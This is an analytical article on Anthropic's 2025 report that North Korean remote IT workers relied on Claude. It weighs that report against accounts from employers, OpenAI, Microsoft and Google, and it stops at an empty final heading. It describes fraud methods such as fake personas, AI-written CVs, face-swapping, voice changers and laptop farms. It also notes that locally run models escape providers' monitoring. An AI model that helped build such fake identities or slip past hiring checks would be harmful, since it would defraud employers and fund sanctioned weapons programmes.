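# Anthropic's 2025 claim that North Korean remote workers depended on Claude to get and keep jobs

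## How the North Korean remote-worker scheme operates

In this scheme, North Korean IT workers use false or borrowed identities to hold remote technical jobs abroad, usually in software development. They work for the North Korean state, and most of their pay goes back to North Korea. The government of North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) uses the scheme to evade international sanctions and help fund nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that some of these workers appeared unable to do their jobs without Claude.

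The scheme ran for years before chatbots were available, and how it ran then affects how surprising Anthropic's claim is. According to Wired's *North Korea Stole Your Job* (2025), the practice of sending trained young IT workers abroad in teams goes back about a decade. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that tracks breaches of the sanctions, reports that developers from one North Korean front company, Chonsurim, freelanced for the same US software firm for eight years, up to November 2024. They must have started around 2016, about six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

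### Selection and training

The fullest official account from before ChatGPT is *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), which the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI published in May of that year to warn employers. It calls the workers "highly skilled" and describes their training. Schools such as Kumsong Academy supply the recruits, and only the top students get into the elite science and technology programmes. About 30,000 students were then studying computing and communications across Pyongyang University of Science and Technology, Kim Chaek University of Technology and Kim Il Sung University. Graduates who became IT workers trained further at regional research centres in North Korea, and many also trained overseas.

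According to Wired, state agencies, including North Korea's foreign intelligence service, pick the highest-scoring graduates of Kim Chaek and the University of Sciences in Pyongsong. The recruiters offer good wages and access to the global internet, which almost nobody in the country has. Training continues after workers are posted abroad. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that Chonsurim rotated its staff in Laos in stages so that experienced workers could train newcomers in programming and English before leaving.

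None of this measures how good the workers were. The number of students at three universities is a poor guide to the ability of the few thousand people sent abroad, and agencies warning employers had little reason to dwell on the weak workers. Some workers did perform poorly. In October 2021, a US cryptocurrency company hired a Chonsurim developer named Choe Song Won, but soon ended the contract because Choe had missed project milestones. By August 2022, Choe was freelancing for another US cryptocurrency company. A worker could therefore fail at one job and find another without using a chatbot.

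Workers also made up for missing skills in an older way, by paying other people to do the work. The U.S. State and Treasury Departments and the FBI described freelancers of other nationalities who completed contracts for the North Koreans, usually without knowing who employed them.

### From identity to payday

For each job, a worker first steals the identity of a real American, living or dead, or rents one from a facilitator, someone outside North Korea who helps the workers. By 2022, people were selling their personal details or renting out their accounts on freelance platforms, and workers backed up the borrowed names with forged driving licences, diplomas and utility bills. Ukrainian facilitators gave Chonsurim's team the credentials of Ukrainian individuals, along with computers in Ukraine that the team controlled from Laos. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team also reported the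 use of temporary phone numbers, ready-verified accounts bought online, and profile photographs from websites that generate fake faces, which is the only one of these three methods that needs AI.

Once a persona is ready, the worker applies for jobs in bulk. Workers use freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, the networking site LinkedIn, and staffing agencies, and they prefer fully remote jobs where the employer does few checks. They build up a record of small completed projects on the platforms, which helps them win larger ones. They can also use one persona as a reference for another, as did a worker who was running at least 12 across Europe and the United States in late 2024. In Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market*, published in August 2025, Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that within 12 hours of one large client posting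 a job, investigators suspected more than 90% of the applicants of being North Korean workers.

Often one person attends the job interview and another does the work. Trevor Hilligoss, a senior vice president at the security firm SpyCloud Labs, told Axios that teams have a hierarchy in which people with very good English do the interviews and, once they have won the job, hand it over to a developer. These interviewers are callers, team members chosen for their spoken English who also attend meetings while others do the technical work. Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security company DTEX, knew of several cases in which hiring managers noticed only weeks later that the new employee looked or behaved differently from the person they had interviewed.

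This arrangement probably predates chatbots too. In 2022 the US agencies noted that teams often included someone proficient in English or Chinese, and that workers favoured text chat over video calls. This matters when judging the workers' skill, because an employer who interviews a caller learns little about the developer, and a developer with poor English may still program competently.

After making a job offer, the employer ships the worker a laptop. The laptop has to stay in the country where the worker claims to live, because a login from China or Russia would raise suspicion. So the worker asks the employer to send it to a new address, giving an excuse such as a sudden move or a sick relative. A facilitator at that address plugs in the laptop and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. A home or office with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

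Christina Chapman's case shows how much work this step can involve. In March 2020 Chapman, then living in a trailer in Minnesota, answered a LinkedIn message from a foreign company that wanted someone to be its face in the United States. Chapman later kept racks of laptops, each with a sticky note giving the false employee's name and employer. According to Wired, Chapman also signed fraudulent documents, passed on salaries and fixed technical faults. Once, a worker gave Chapman 20 minutes' notice to join a video meeting and follow an IT technician's instructions, because the laptop would have to restart several times and the worker could not manage that remotely. Prosecutors alleged that Chapman was promised up to 30% of the money. The prosecution's totals were 90 laptops, 309 jobs and $17.1 million in salaries (Gerut, 2025, *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past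 12 months*). A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

Other laptop farms were smaller but worked the same way. The U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes two operators, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who helped workers get jobs at more than 100 US companies using the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans.

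The workers then do the job from abroad or, increasingly, from inside North Korea. Wired described teams of 10 to 20 young men who share an apartment and work there for up to 14 hours a day, matching their employers' time zones. A manager holds each of them to a quota, which the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team put at a minimum of $10,000 a month. The quota pushes workers to hold several jobs at once. One worker based in Laos was employed by at least three US companies in June 2024. Some workers last only days before an employer finds out, others last a year or more, and a few have earned warm praise from managers at the companies that hired them.

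The employer pays the salary into a facilitator's bank account, or into an account that the worker has opened under a false name with a payment service such as Payoneer or PayPal. The money then moves to front companies in China, or into cryptocurrency that brokers later exchange for ordinary money. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reported on two Russians whom the US Treasury sanctioned that October; one of them had allegedly exchanged about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency on behalf of a single North Korean company since 2024. After the state, the parent organisation and various superiors have taken their shares, a worker may keep as little as 5 to 10% of gross income.

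### How large the scheme is

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 North Korean IT workers were abroad in early 2025, most of them in China, and another 450 to 1,200 were in North Korea. A United Nations panel had put the number overseas at 3,000 to 10,000 in 2023. South Korea's intelligence service gave a figure of 8,400 for 2024, but that also includes military hackers and cryptocurrency thieves. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) argues for distinguishing these groups because IT workers exist mainly to earn wages, though some have taken part in thefts, and they do not necessarily have a hacking unit's skills.

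The most widely quoted count of affected employers comes from the security company CrowdStrike (2025), which found more than 320 companies that had hired such workers in the previous 12 months. That was a rise of 220%, which implies about 100 the year before. CrowdStrike linked the growth to the workers' use of generative AI. The count alone is not enough to establish that link, because it covers only the cases CrowdStrike came across and would also rise if more employers had started looking.

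All nine security officials who spoke to Axios in August 2025 said that every Fortune 500 company they had met (one of the 500 largest in the United States by revenue) had hired a North Korean IT worker by mistake. Because their job is to find such workers, their experience can't show what share of companies hired one, but it suggests that the scheme was reaching large companies with proper hiring departments as well as careless start-ups.

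The latest official annual figure for the scheme's revenue is nearly $800 million in 2024, from the U.S. Treasury Department's March 2026 release *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. That appears to be the top of a wide range, since the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team put 2024 earnings at $350 million to $800 million. When the department imposed further sanctions in October 2026, it cited only "hundreds of millions of dollars", as relayed by Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026).

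The revenue range is hard to reconcile with the estimated number of workers. If all 3,200 workers at the upper end of the estimate brought in $10,000 a month, the total would be $384 million a year, just above the bottom of the revenue range. Either there are more workers than the eleven governments could confirm, a few very high earners make up the difference, or the top figure of $800 million is too high. The governments also judged that revenue was modestly lower in 2024 than in 2023. The estimates are so loose that this drop may mean nothing, but it is no sign of a surge in earnings during ChatGPT's second full year.

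### What was known about AI use before Anthropic's report

Security companies had noticed the workers' interest in AI some months earlier. In April 2025, the login-software company Okta published *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams*. Its analysts took people whom US authorities and trusted third parties had identified as agents of the scheme, and looked at which online services they signed in to.

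Okta found AI in use at every step of getting hired. Facilitators used services that rewrite a CV and test it repeatedly against the software employers use to filter applications. Other services filled in forms and tracked applications for many personas at once, or translated and summarised messages sent to dozens of phone and email accounts. Before interviews, candidates could practise in front of a webcam with an AI interviewer that criticised their answers and lighting. Okta also saw facilitators signing in to recruiters' own platforms, and suspected they were posting fake vacancies to study genuine job-seekers' applications. For the work itself, workers had general chatbots and short courses in unfamiliar programming languages.

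Okta concluded from this that facilitators were keeping "minimally skilled, non-native English-speaking workers" in software engineering jobs. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion four months later. The evidence that the workers were "minimally skilled" is thin. Okta's analysts acknowledged that they could not see past the login page, so they inferred how people used each service from what it offers. A login does not show whether the user wanted a chatbot to write a whole program or tidy up an email. The short courses are just as ambiguous, since experienced programmers also take them when a job calls for a language they have not used.

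CrowdStrike's account, published in early August 2025, covered more of the working day. In Gerut's summary, workers used chatbots to draft emails and answer colleagues on the messaging service Slack, which made their writing sound fluent and helped them hold several jobs at once. In interviews, they used AI to prompt their answers, help with coding tests and alter their faces on video. CrowdStrike hedged its claim about face-swapping, calling it "very likely" in one passage and writing in another that workers "reportedly" did it. Its investigators had seen workers search for face-swapping applications and pay premium prices for deepfake subscriptions. Face-swapping could let one person with good English interview for the same post several times under different faces, so a team would need fewer callers. CrowdStrike also wrote that AI code tools "assist" the workers in their duties, a weaker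 claim about programming than Okta's.

A Wired reporter watched live as Simon Wijckmans, the founder of a web security start-up, interviewed two suspected North Korean workers. One, who called himself Nic, was asked about web security and began talking about border patrols and immigration law. Wijckmans and the reporter guessed that an AI tool had misread Border Gateway Protocol, a system for routing internet traffic. The other, "Harry", handled the general questions but looked confused when they became more technical. He blamed his microphone, left the call, and came back a couple of minutes later with clearer answers. The reporter could not tell whether Harry had restarted a chatbot or found a colleague to coach him.

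## Anthropic's case that AI replaced the workers' skills

Anthropic could read what the workers typed to Claude, whereas Okta's analysts could see only which AI services they signed in to. Four pages of Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, published in late August 2025 by the team that investigates misuse of Claude, describe how North Korean IT workers used the model. The team's main finding was that the workers could not do the technical work or communicate professionally without AI (the dependency claim). The team also concluded that North Korea no longer had to train people for years before putting them into engineering jobs.

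The investigators identified the first accounts using public reporting on the scheme, then found more by exchanging intelligence privately with other organisations. They described the search in a company video, which has a transcript on Hugging Face. About 10% of what they saw looked suspicious, because the users were inventing CVs or rehearsing interview answers. The rest looked like everyday questions, so the team also relied on the network infrastructure behind the accounts, which governments and security companies were already tracking.

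Picking accounts by their infrastructure helps Anthropic's case because it does not select for beginners' questions. It may still favour careless operators, whose connections somebody had already traced.

Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its tools for matching known traces of the scheme against activity on its platform. It also passed its findings to the authorities, according to the web post it published with the report.

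### What Claude did at each stage

Anthropic divided the operation into four phases and found that the workers used Claude in all of them. It illustrated the phases with sample prompts labelled "simulated". Its team wrote these prompts for demonstration, so they show what the investigators thought was typical and are not extracts from the workers' conversations.

In the first phase, when operators built a persona, they had Claude write professional backgrounds, project portfolios and consistent career histories. They also asked about cultural references that a real applicant would know. In one simulated exchange, the user checks whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science, then claims a master's degree from there. Another user asks which country the name Isabella Martinez comes from and wants an example of an Australian phone number. A third asks for a summary of past work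 in simple English, without "AI terms", presumably so that an employer would not suspect a chatbot had written it.

When applying for jobs, operators used Claude to tailor CVs to job advertisements, write cover letters and prepare answers to technical questions. In one simulated prompt, the user asks for a breakdown of the fully remote job market by programming language for every US state. In another, the user pastes in a message from a client recruiting developers for the XRP Ledger, a cryptocurrency network, and asks how best to reply. Anthropic also reported that Claude helped operators in real time during coding tests. This matters most for the dependency claim because many employers use coding tests to check that applicants can program.

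Once hired, operators had to deliver code, talk to their teams and respond to colleagues' reviews of their work. Anthropic wrote that the dependency "intensifies" at this point, and judged about 80% of the Claude usage to be consistent with active employment. In the video, the team described operators who gave Claude their project manager's whole task list and asked how to get started, something one of the speakers also reported doing now.

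The simulated prompts that Anthropic chose to show a lack of technical knowledge vary considerably in difficulty. Two are beginners' questions about how to check whether the programming language Go is installed and how to use the email program Outlook. In another, a user asks for help setting up Kafka, which passes streams of data between programs, inside Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. A competent web developer could easily need help with that. Anthropic did not indicate how common either kind of question was.

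The examples about language and culture are more convincing. One simulated user asks what the characters ^_^ mean, and another is puzzled by a message about the "first picnic of the season". In the video, the investigators recalled a user who asked Claude what a muffin was and then how it differed from a cupcake. Someone who asks such questions probably did not grow up in the United States, whatever is on their CV, but may still be able to program.

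The last phase is revenue. Anthropic cited the FBI on how much the scheme earns and inferred that each operator can now "likely" hold several jobs at once, which would have been impossible without AI. Some workers did hold several jobs, but Anthropic did not say how many the people behind the Claude accounts held, before or after they started using Claude.

### The usage figures

Anthropic also sorted the activity on the accounts into four categories:

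| Category | Share of activity | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend development | 61% | Building the parts of websites and apps that users see, with tools such as React, Vue and Angular |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts, general programming, algorithms |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews, coaching, drafting and practising answers |
| Backend development | 3% | Server software and the interfaces through which programs exchange data |

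The three programming categories add up to 90%, more than the 80% that Anthropic considered consistent with employment. If both figures cover the same activity, at least a tenth of that activity was programming outside a job, perhaps for coding tests, portfolios or practice. Anthropic did not explain how the two figures relate.

The four categories add up to 100%, yet none of them covers emails, workplace messages or invented identities. Anthropic either counted those conversations under other headings or left them out, so the table can't show how heavily the workers relied on Claude to communicate, which is half of the dependency claim. For programming, the table shows what kind of work they brought to Claude but not what they did without it.

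Anthropic also referred to "a large number of accounts" without giving the number, and did not estimate how many people used them or state the period covered. It did not explain how it classified the activity, or whether the percentages count messages, conversations or something else. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep some of this from the workers. But the same report says that a different North Korean group, which spreads malware through fake job offers, created four accounts on 22 October 2024, and that Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before anyone had entered a prompt. Without similar details for the IT workers, a reader cannot tell whether the 61% describes hundreds of people over a year or one team over a few weeks.

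### The argument about training

Anthropic's reasoning runs in four steps:

1. North Korean IT workers used to go through years of specialised training, so the state could deploy only as many as it could train. This limit is the training bottleneck.
2. The operators behind these accounts cannot write basic code or communicate professionally in English on their own.
3. They nevertheless pass technical interviews, keep full-time engineering jobs and deliver work that satisfies their employers.
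4. AI has therefore removed the training bottleneck.

Anthropic describes the workers' technical competence as "simulated rather than possessed". Interviews and daily work are supposed to expose people who can't do the job. If someone with no real skill can get through both by using Claude, North Korea no longer has to rely on graduates of Kim Chaek University of Technology to earn Western salaries, and can draw on far more people. Anthropic's team also believed that the workers were doing useful work, since employers would otherwise fire them, and so were more than impostors collecting a few pay cheques before being caught.

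But the argument works only if the people who cannot program are the same people who hold the jobs. Anthropic drew its evidence of inability from the accounts it investigated. For the jobs at Fortune 500 companies, it relied on "public reporting" and did not say which of the many available reports it meant. In May 2025, for instance, Fortune (2025) reported that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies had hired thousands of North Korean IT workers. But the same article described the scheme's members as "trained technologists", so reporting of this kind does not establish that unskilled people were getting the jobs.

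The 80% figure is the link between the accounts and actual employment, and it is based on Anthropic's judgement of what the usage looked like. Anthropic named no employer and did not follow any one operator from interview to payday. The team also acknowledged in the video that "one individual or many individuals" might be doing a single job, which it offered as the reason some employers rated these workers highly. If several people share a job, the person asking Claude about muffins may have a colleague who programs well.

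Anthropic did not report testing what the operators could do without Claude; it inferred their inability from what they asked. It also gave no information about their education. This leaves a gap in the last step of its argument, because the training bottleneck is gone only if North Korea can send out people who have not had the training. The operators in these accounts might have been weak students from the same universities as other workers.

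### How the wording changed

Anthropic was more careful in some places than in others. In the summary of the case, the operators "appear unable" to perform basic technical tasks. Two pages later they "cannot independently write basic code", and the list of dependencies after that begins with the word "cannot". The web post, which is much shorter and easier to read, keeps only the firmer version and drops other qualifications as well:

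| Point | Full report | Web post |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to program | Operators "appear unable" in one place and "cannot" in others | Operators "cannot otherwise write basic code" |
| Jobs at Fortune 500 companies | Held "according to public reporting" | Part of what Anthropic "discovered" |
| Training as a limit | "Likely created a bottleneck" | "A major bottleneck" |
| Effect of AI | "Effectively removed this constraint" | "Eliminated this constraint" |

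The difference between Anthropic's web post and its full report that matters most is about the Fortune 500 jobs. A reader of the web post would think Anthropic had traced its own users to jobs at some of the largest US firms, but in the full report Anthropic credits that information to others.

The full report also contains a milder version of the claim about skill. Anthropic describes "operators with limited technical skills" in one passage, and the heading below it is "From elite training to AI augmentation". Augmentation means adding to an ability that somebody already has. A weak programmer who becomes employable with Claude's help achieves much more than he would alone, but his case is different from that of someone who holds an engineering job and can't program at all. The report supports both readings, and Anthropic did not choose between them.

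In interviews, the team mostly made the stronger claim. Its leader, Jacob Klein, spoke to The Verge on the day the report came out. *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* (Field, 2025) quotes him describing "people who don't know how to write code" and who were "just asking Claude to do everything". He added that once they had a job, they used Claude mostly to keep it. His description of the usual recruit was broader than the report's account of elite training. He said North Korea typically looked for people who had been to college, had IT experience or could communicate to some degree in English.

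The team was less consistent in the video. One speaker said the need for highly trained workers was "starting to shift", a weaker claim than that AI has eliminated this constraint. Soon afterwards, a speaker said "you don't need any technical skills", because Claude can help with each barrier. When the interviewer raised Fortune 500 companies, a speaker replied that the workers were "targeting all the way up to Fortune 500", along with start-ups and medium-sized firms, though targeting a company does not mean getting hired there.

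### How others repeated the claim, and Anthropic's 2026 report

Much of the press coverage followed the firmer wording. Two days after publication, Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) presented the jobs at Fortune 500 companies as Anthropic's own discovery. PC Gamer reported that the scheme had until then required a lot of specialised training. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) was more careful, describing scams that "targeted" Fortune 500 companies.

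Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, repeated Anthropic's claim in the strongest terms. It wrote in *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* that the operatives "couldn't write code or communicate professionally without AI assistance", yet passed interviews and did satisfactory work. It told heads of security that checking remote workers' technical competence was now a critical part of their job. Forrester had no evidence beyond Anthropic's report, so its agreement does not make the claim more likely to be true.

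The German technology site heise online praised Anthropic for avoiding vagueness. heise online's *Threat report* describes the cases as "events that actually happened" rather than theory or laboratory tests. That is fair in that real operatives did use Claude. But the claim that they couldn't have managed without it is an inference, and the worker case is vague about the details that would help readers check it.

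Anthropic returned to the wider thesis a year later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The report argues that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between well-resourced state operations and individuals, and one of its headings is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and fraud, but has no case about North Korean IT workers. Its main fraud case is a network of dating apps run by a studio in China.

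The nearest parallel in the 2026 report is the case of an operator aligned with the Chinese government who knew no Arabic but used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. This is good evidence that a model can substitute for language skills in a live conversation, which makes it more plausible that the North Korean workers depended on Claude for language. The cases are mixed on technical skill. For example, the people who used Claude to write weapons software already had expertise in the hardware it was for.

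In 2026, Anthropic also defined uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". In its cyberattack cases, it tried to judge this by speed, scale and depth. It found little uplift in the case of a researcher who spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with two of the weaker Claude models, whose help it estimated was limited and mostly clerical.

For the IT workers, speed would mean how much faster they finished a task with Claude, scale would mean how many more jobs they could hold, and depth would mean the work they could not have done without it. The claim that they depended on Claude is mainly about depth, and the inference about holding several jobs is about scale. Supporting either one requires comparing the same workers with and without AI, and the 2025 report makes no such comparison.

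## The case that the workers were skilled, and doubts about the evidence

Hardly anyone seems to have disputed Anthropic's claim about the workers by name. The case against it comes mainly from employers, investigators and other AI companies that described the same workforce. Few of them were responding to Anthropic, and some spoke before it had published anything.

### Employers who thought the workers were good

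Eight days before Anthropic's report came out, Axios published several accounts of workers who were very good at their jobs. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, recalled what one employer said when told that an employee was probably a North Korean fraudster: "You guys better be right, because that is my best guy." Alexandra Rose, a director at the security company Sophos, said many of the workers were so talented that managers were reluctant to believe they could be in North Korea.

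Barnhart, the DTEX investigator, had made a similar point in July in *Six signs North Korea has agents in your company* (Barnhart, 2025). He described employees who "crushed deadlines, asked no questions" and then disappeared, and he counted them among the highest-performing remote workers.

*DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (Collier, 2025) lists projects that North Korean workers had taken on in the United Kingdom. The simplest involved adding pages to existing websites. Others required smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and one was a web application that used AI. Collier, who works for Google, took the list to indicate "a broad range of technical expertise". Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, a joint study with IBM's security researchers, likewise refers to "thousands of skilled IT professionals". Collier's list shows what clients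 wanted, but Collier did not report how well the workers completed the projects or whether a chatbot helped.

The managers' testimony is stronger because they had seen the work. They also defended the employee after hearing that the person was an impostor, when they had every reason to find fault. But their testimony is second-hand, and it reached the public through security companies, which have some interest in making the workers sound formidable. Joyce's story is about one unnamed person at an unknown date.

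Nearly all of this is compatible with Anthropic's claim, because Anthropic also reported that the workers' output satisfied their employers. A manager who reviews finished code can judge its quality but can't tell whether the employee or Claude wrote it, so the "best guy" may have done well because of Claude.

That explanation can't account for the years before chatbots. Chonsurim's developers had been freelancing for the same US software firm for about six years when ChatGPT came out, so at least some North Korean workers could keep a client without it. The explanation is also a little unconvincing for the top performers of 2024 and 2025. The best engineer on a team usually has to choose between designs and notice when a suggested fix is wrong, which someone who can't program would have found hard even with Claude's help.

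Anthropic's better reply is that these were different workers. In his interview with Field, Klein said the users his team had found were less qualified than North Korea's usual recruits. On this view, the people asking Claude for everything are a newer group than the engineers whom managers praised.

If North Korea has added less capable recruits to a skilled workforce, that would explain all the testimony, but it makes the claim smaller. The importance of the change then depends on how many of these recruits there are, and Anthropic gave no number. Anthropic's own team also suggested that several people might be doing one job, which doesn't fit either side's account very well. In that case, "my best guy" could have been three people, only one of whom could program well.

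### AI as an aid to a scheme that already worked

A second argument is that AI may not have changed much, even though the workers used it heavily. Comments by Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast about North Korean hacking, could support either side. In the BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers*, he says that North Korean workers are often cut off from the outside world "culturally and technically", and that AI "can help them leap over those barriers, allowing them to get hired". He also says that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves".

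White's remark about crime waves, which a sceptic might quote, was about AI and crime in general. He went on to discuss ransomware, which he said still often gets in through phishing emails and software flaws. His comments about the workers are closer to Anthropic's view, though saying that AI helps someone over a barrier to being hired is a weaker claim than saying they can't do the job without it.

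Microsoft has come closer to offering a rival account. It tracks the workers as Jasper Sleet. Its report *Jasper Sleet* (2025), published in June, two months before Anthropic's, said they had used AI since 2024 to improve "the scale and sophistication of their operations". Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published in March, called AI a "force multiplier" for hackers and fraudsters, meaning that it speeds up their work while people keep control of the decisions. The workers were one of the main examples in that report.

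Some of the uses that Microsoft described are plainly deceptive. Workers put their own faces into stolen identity documents with a face-swapping application and disguised their accents in interviews with voice-changing software. But once they had a job, they used chatbots as many other employees do, for example to translate a message or answer an email. Microsoft wrote that AI-generated code helped them meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains". The word "even" suggests that its analysts thought the workers knew other domains well.

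Microsoft's Greg Schloemer, who studies North Korean groups, also described a different bottleneck on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026). He said one limit on the scheme had been how quickly workers could build believable personas, each of which needed CVs, LinkedIn pages and cover letters. AI had completely removed that limit, he said, and workers were now limited by the number of hours in a day to apply for jobs.

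If Schloemer is right, AI lets the same trained people apply for many more jobs, whereas if Anthropic is right, it lets untrained people do those jobs. Either change would increase the number of companies that hire North Korean workers, so CrowdStrike's finding of rapid growth is consistent with both explanations. Evidence about the new workers' training could distinguish between them, though both effects may be happening together. Schloemer expected AI to narrow the gap between North Korea's weaker and stronger hacking groups, so he evidently did not think it helped only capable people.

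OpenAI saw most of the same behaviour earlier than Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes dozens of banned accounts whose users probably belonged to the scheme. They used ChatGPT to answer technical questions in interviews and, after apparently being hired, to write code, fix faults and message colleagues. They also asked it for excuses for avoiding video calls or working odd hours. OpenAI's June follow-up also describes the use of ChatGPT for coding assignments and attempts to produce tailored CVs automatically. OpenAI judged that the users had probably built AI into every step "to increase their efficiency". It did not write in either report that they were unable to do the work themselves.

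Google's observations were narrower. Google (2025) reported in January that North Korean groups had used its Gemini model to draft cover letters, look up average salaries and ask about jobs on LinkedIn. It said many of these topics "would be common for anyone researching and applying for jobs". Some workers also held accounts with a company that pays people to help train AI models, though Google did not say what they did there.

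People sometimes also cite Google's more general conclusions, but those are mostly about hackers. Joyce wrote in late 2025 that hostile groups had used Gemini mostly for productivity gains until January of that year, and that some had since begun experimenting with malware that uses AI while it runs. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found no "breakthrough capabilities" among state hacking groups by the end of 2025. This finding has little bearing on the workers, because a tool that gives an expert hacker nothing new could still let a beginner do a web development job.

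Anthropic could respond that the other companies saw less. OpenAI acknowledged that it had seen only a small portion of the activity and could not confirm the users' nationality or whether they had succeeded. Google's examples were about finding work and included little about doing it. These companies described how the workers used AI but did not say whether the workers could have managed without it.

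The scheme's age also gives the sceptics little support. Anthropic stated in its web post that the operation "began before the adoption of LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and its claim is about who can now take part. The word "aid" covers a wide range, from saving a good developer an hour a day to making a poor one barely employable.

*The Offline Turn*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 (2026), takes roughly this middle position. It reviews thirty months of reporting on North Korea and AI and concludes that the regime has "found a way to make mediocre operators productive", without gaining abilities it could not otherwise have had. That seems a sensible reading, but the article counts Anthropic's report among its evidence, so it can't independently support that report.

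### What usage records can show

The most serious doubt is whether people's requests to Claude show what they could do themselves. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two teams of ten North Korean workers each share a set of Claude accounts.

| | Team with three developers | Team in which nobody can code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent each week | 3 able developers send 20 each, and 7 callers send 120 each | 10 people send 90 each |
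| Total | 60 + 840 = 900 | 900 |
| Advanced questions | 60, from the developers | 60, copied from employers' task lists |
| Basic questions | 840, from the callers | 840, from everyone |
| Without AI | The developers can still write the code | Nobody can write the code |

The pooled prompts would look the same in both cases, with 900 questions, 93% of them basic. But the first team still needs three people who have learned to program, so North Korea's capacity to train developers still limits how many such teams it can field. That limit no longer applies to teams like the second.

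Teams like the first one exist. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a caller with "no technical skills" whose colleagues did the technical work. Such a caller has to talk about code that someone else wrote, and some of Anthropic's simulated prompts read like preparation for that. In one, the user pastes in the code for a settings page and asks for an explanation. Another user does not recognise a standard database address that most web developers would know.

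Some of the people who asked Claude for help may not have been North Korean. OpenAI found signs that the core group had hired outside contractors, possibly including people in Africa, who used ChatGPT to complete job applications. If such contractors also used the accounts Anthropic examined, their questions would not be evidence about North Korean training.

The example assumes that people shared accounts. If each person had their own, Anthropic could have seen three accounts with a few hard questions and seven with many easy ones. Readers can't check, because Anthropic published only pooled percentages. The example also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's finding that frontend development made up 61% of the activity, since a caller has little reason to build web pages. Either many of those requests were for explanations, or the people doing the development were asking for a lot of help.

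Asking for a lot of help does not prove inability either. Anthropic says that Claude writes much of the company's code, and nobody would conclude from its engineers' prompts that they can't program. Models were weaker in 2025, when the North Korean accounts were active, so heavy use may have been a slightly better sign of weak skills then, but it was still a poor one.

Anthropic's best answer is that it had evidence beyond how much the operators used Claude. It reported that they could not build basic frontend components "without step-by-step AI guidance" and needed help with routine debugging. An experienced developer may hand Claude a whole task, but rarely needs to ask how to check whether a programming language is installed. Full conversations can reveal even more, because they show whether a user notices a mistake in Claude's answer or just pastes the error message back. Anthropic's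 investigators could read those conversations, so their judgement deserves some weight.

Anthropic published only simulated prompts and pooled percentages, so no one else can make the same judgement. Even the low figure for backend development, 3%, could mean either that the workers did little backend work or that those who did it needed little help.

Three months later, in November 2025, Anthropic reported a different case, saying that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out a largely automated hacking campaign. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had withheld evidence, and The Stack collected their criticism. One, who writes as djnn, said such reports normally list domain names, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders check their own networks, and that little in this one was verifiable. Another, Kostas T, made the same complaint.

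Traces of that kind would help an employer find a North Korean impostor but would not show whether the impostor could code. A sample of real conversations with identifying details removed, along with counts for each account, would be more useful for judging that. The risk of teaching the workers to avoid detection is a fair reason to withhold network addresses but a weaker reason to withhold the number of accounts.

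### Whether relying on AI exposes the workers

One reader in an online discussion of Anthropic's report drew nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that the criminals had created a chokepoint by relying on a company's AI system, and that this was how they got caught. Years of training leave no log on an American company's servers, so crime that depends on AI might suit governments better than the kind it replaces.

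OpenAI had made a similar observation in June 2025. It wrote that using AI at every step had probably made the suspected workers more efficient but "also increased their exposure", because investigators could follow the whole operation and share what they learned.

Another commenter doubted that this would last, because open models tend to gain the abilities that other models already have, and they become cheaper to run. People can run an open model on their own computers, where no company reads their prompts or bans their accounts. A third commenter guessed that open models were about a year behind.

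Some later evidence supports the doubters. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had run AI models on a server it controlled. As cyberwarrior76 points out, this deprives outsiders of the logs from which they have learned most of what they know about such groups' use of AI. Nobody has independently confirmed the finding. It also concerns hackers rather than IT workers, who may have less need to hide because most of what they ask a chatbot looks like ordinary office work.

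Anthropic's bans could have tested the dependency claim. If the workers could not do their jobs without AI, those who lost their Claude accounts should have started missing deadlines and losing jobs, unless they quickly found another model. Competent developers would have kept working, but more slowly. Anthropic's 2025 report does not describe what happened to the workers after Anthropic banned them.

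## What later investigations show about skill, interviews and scale

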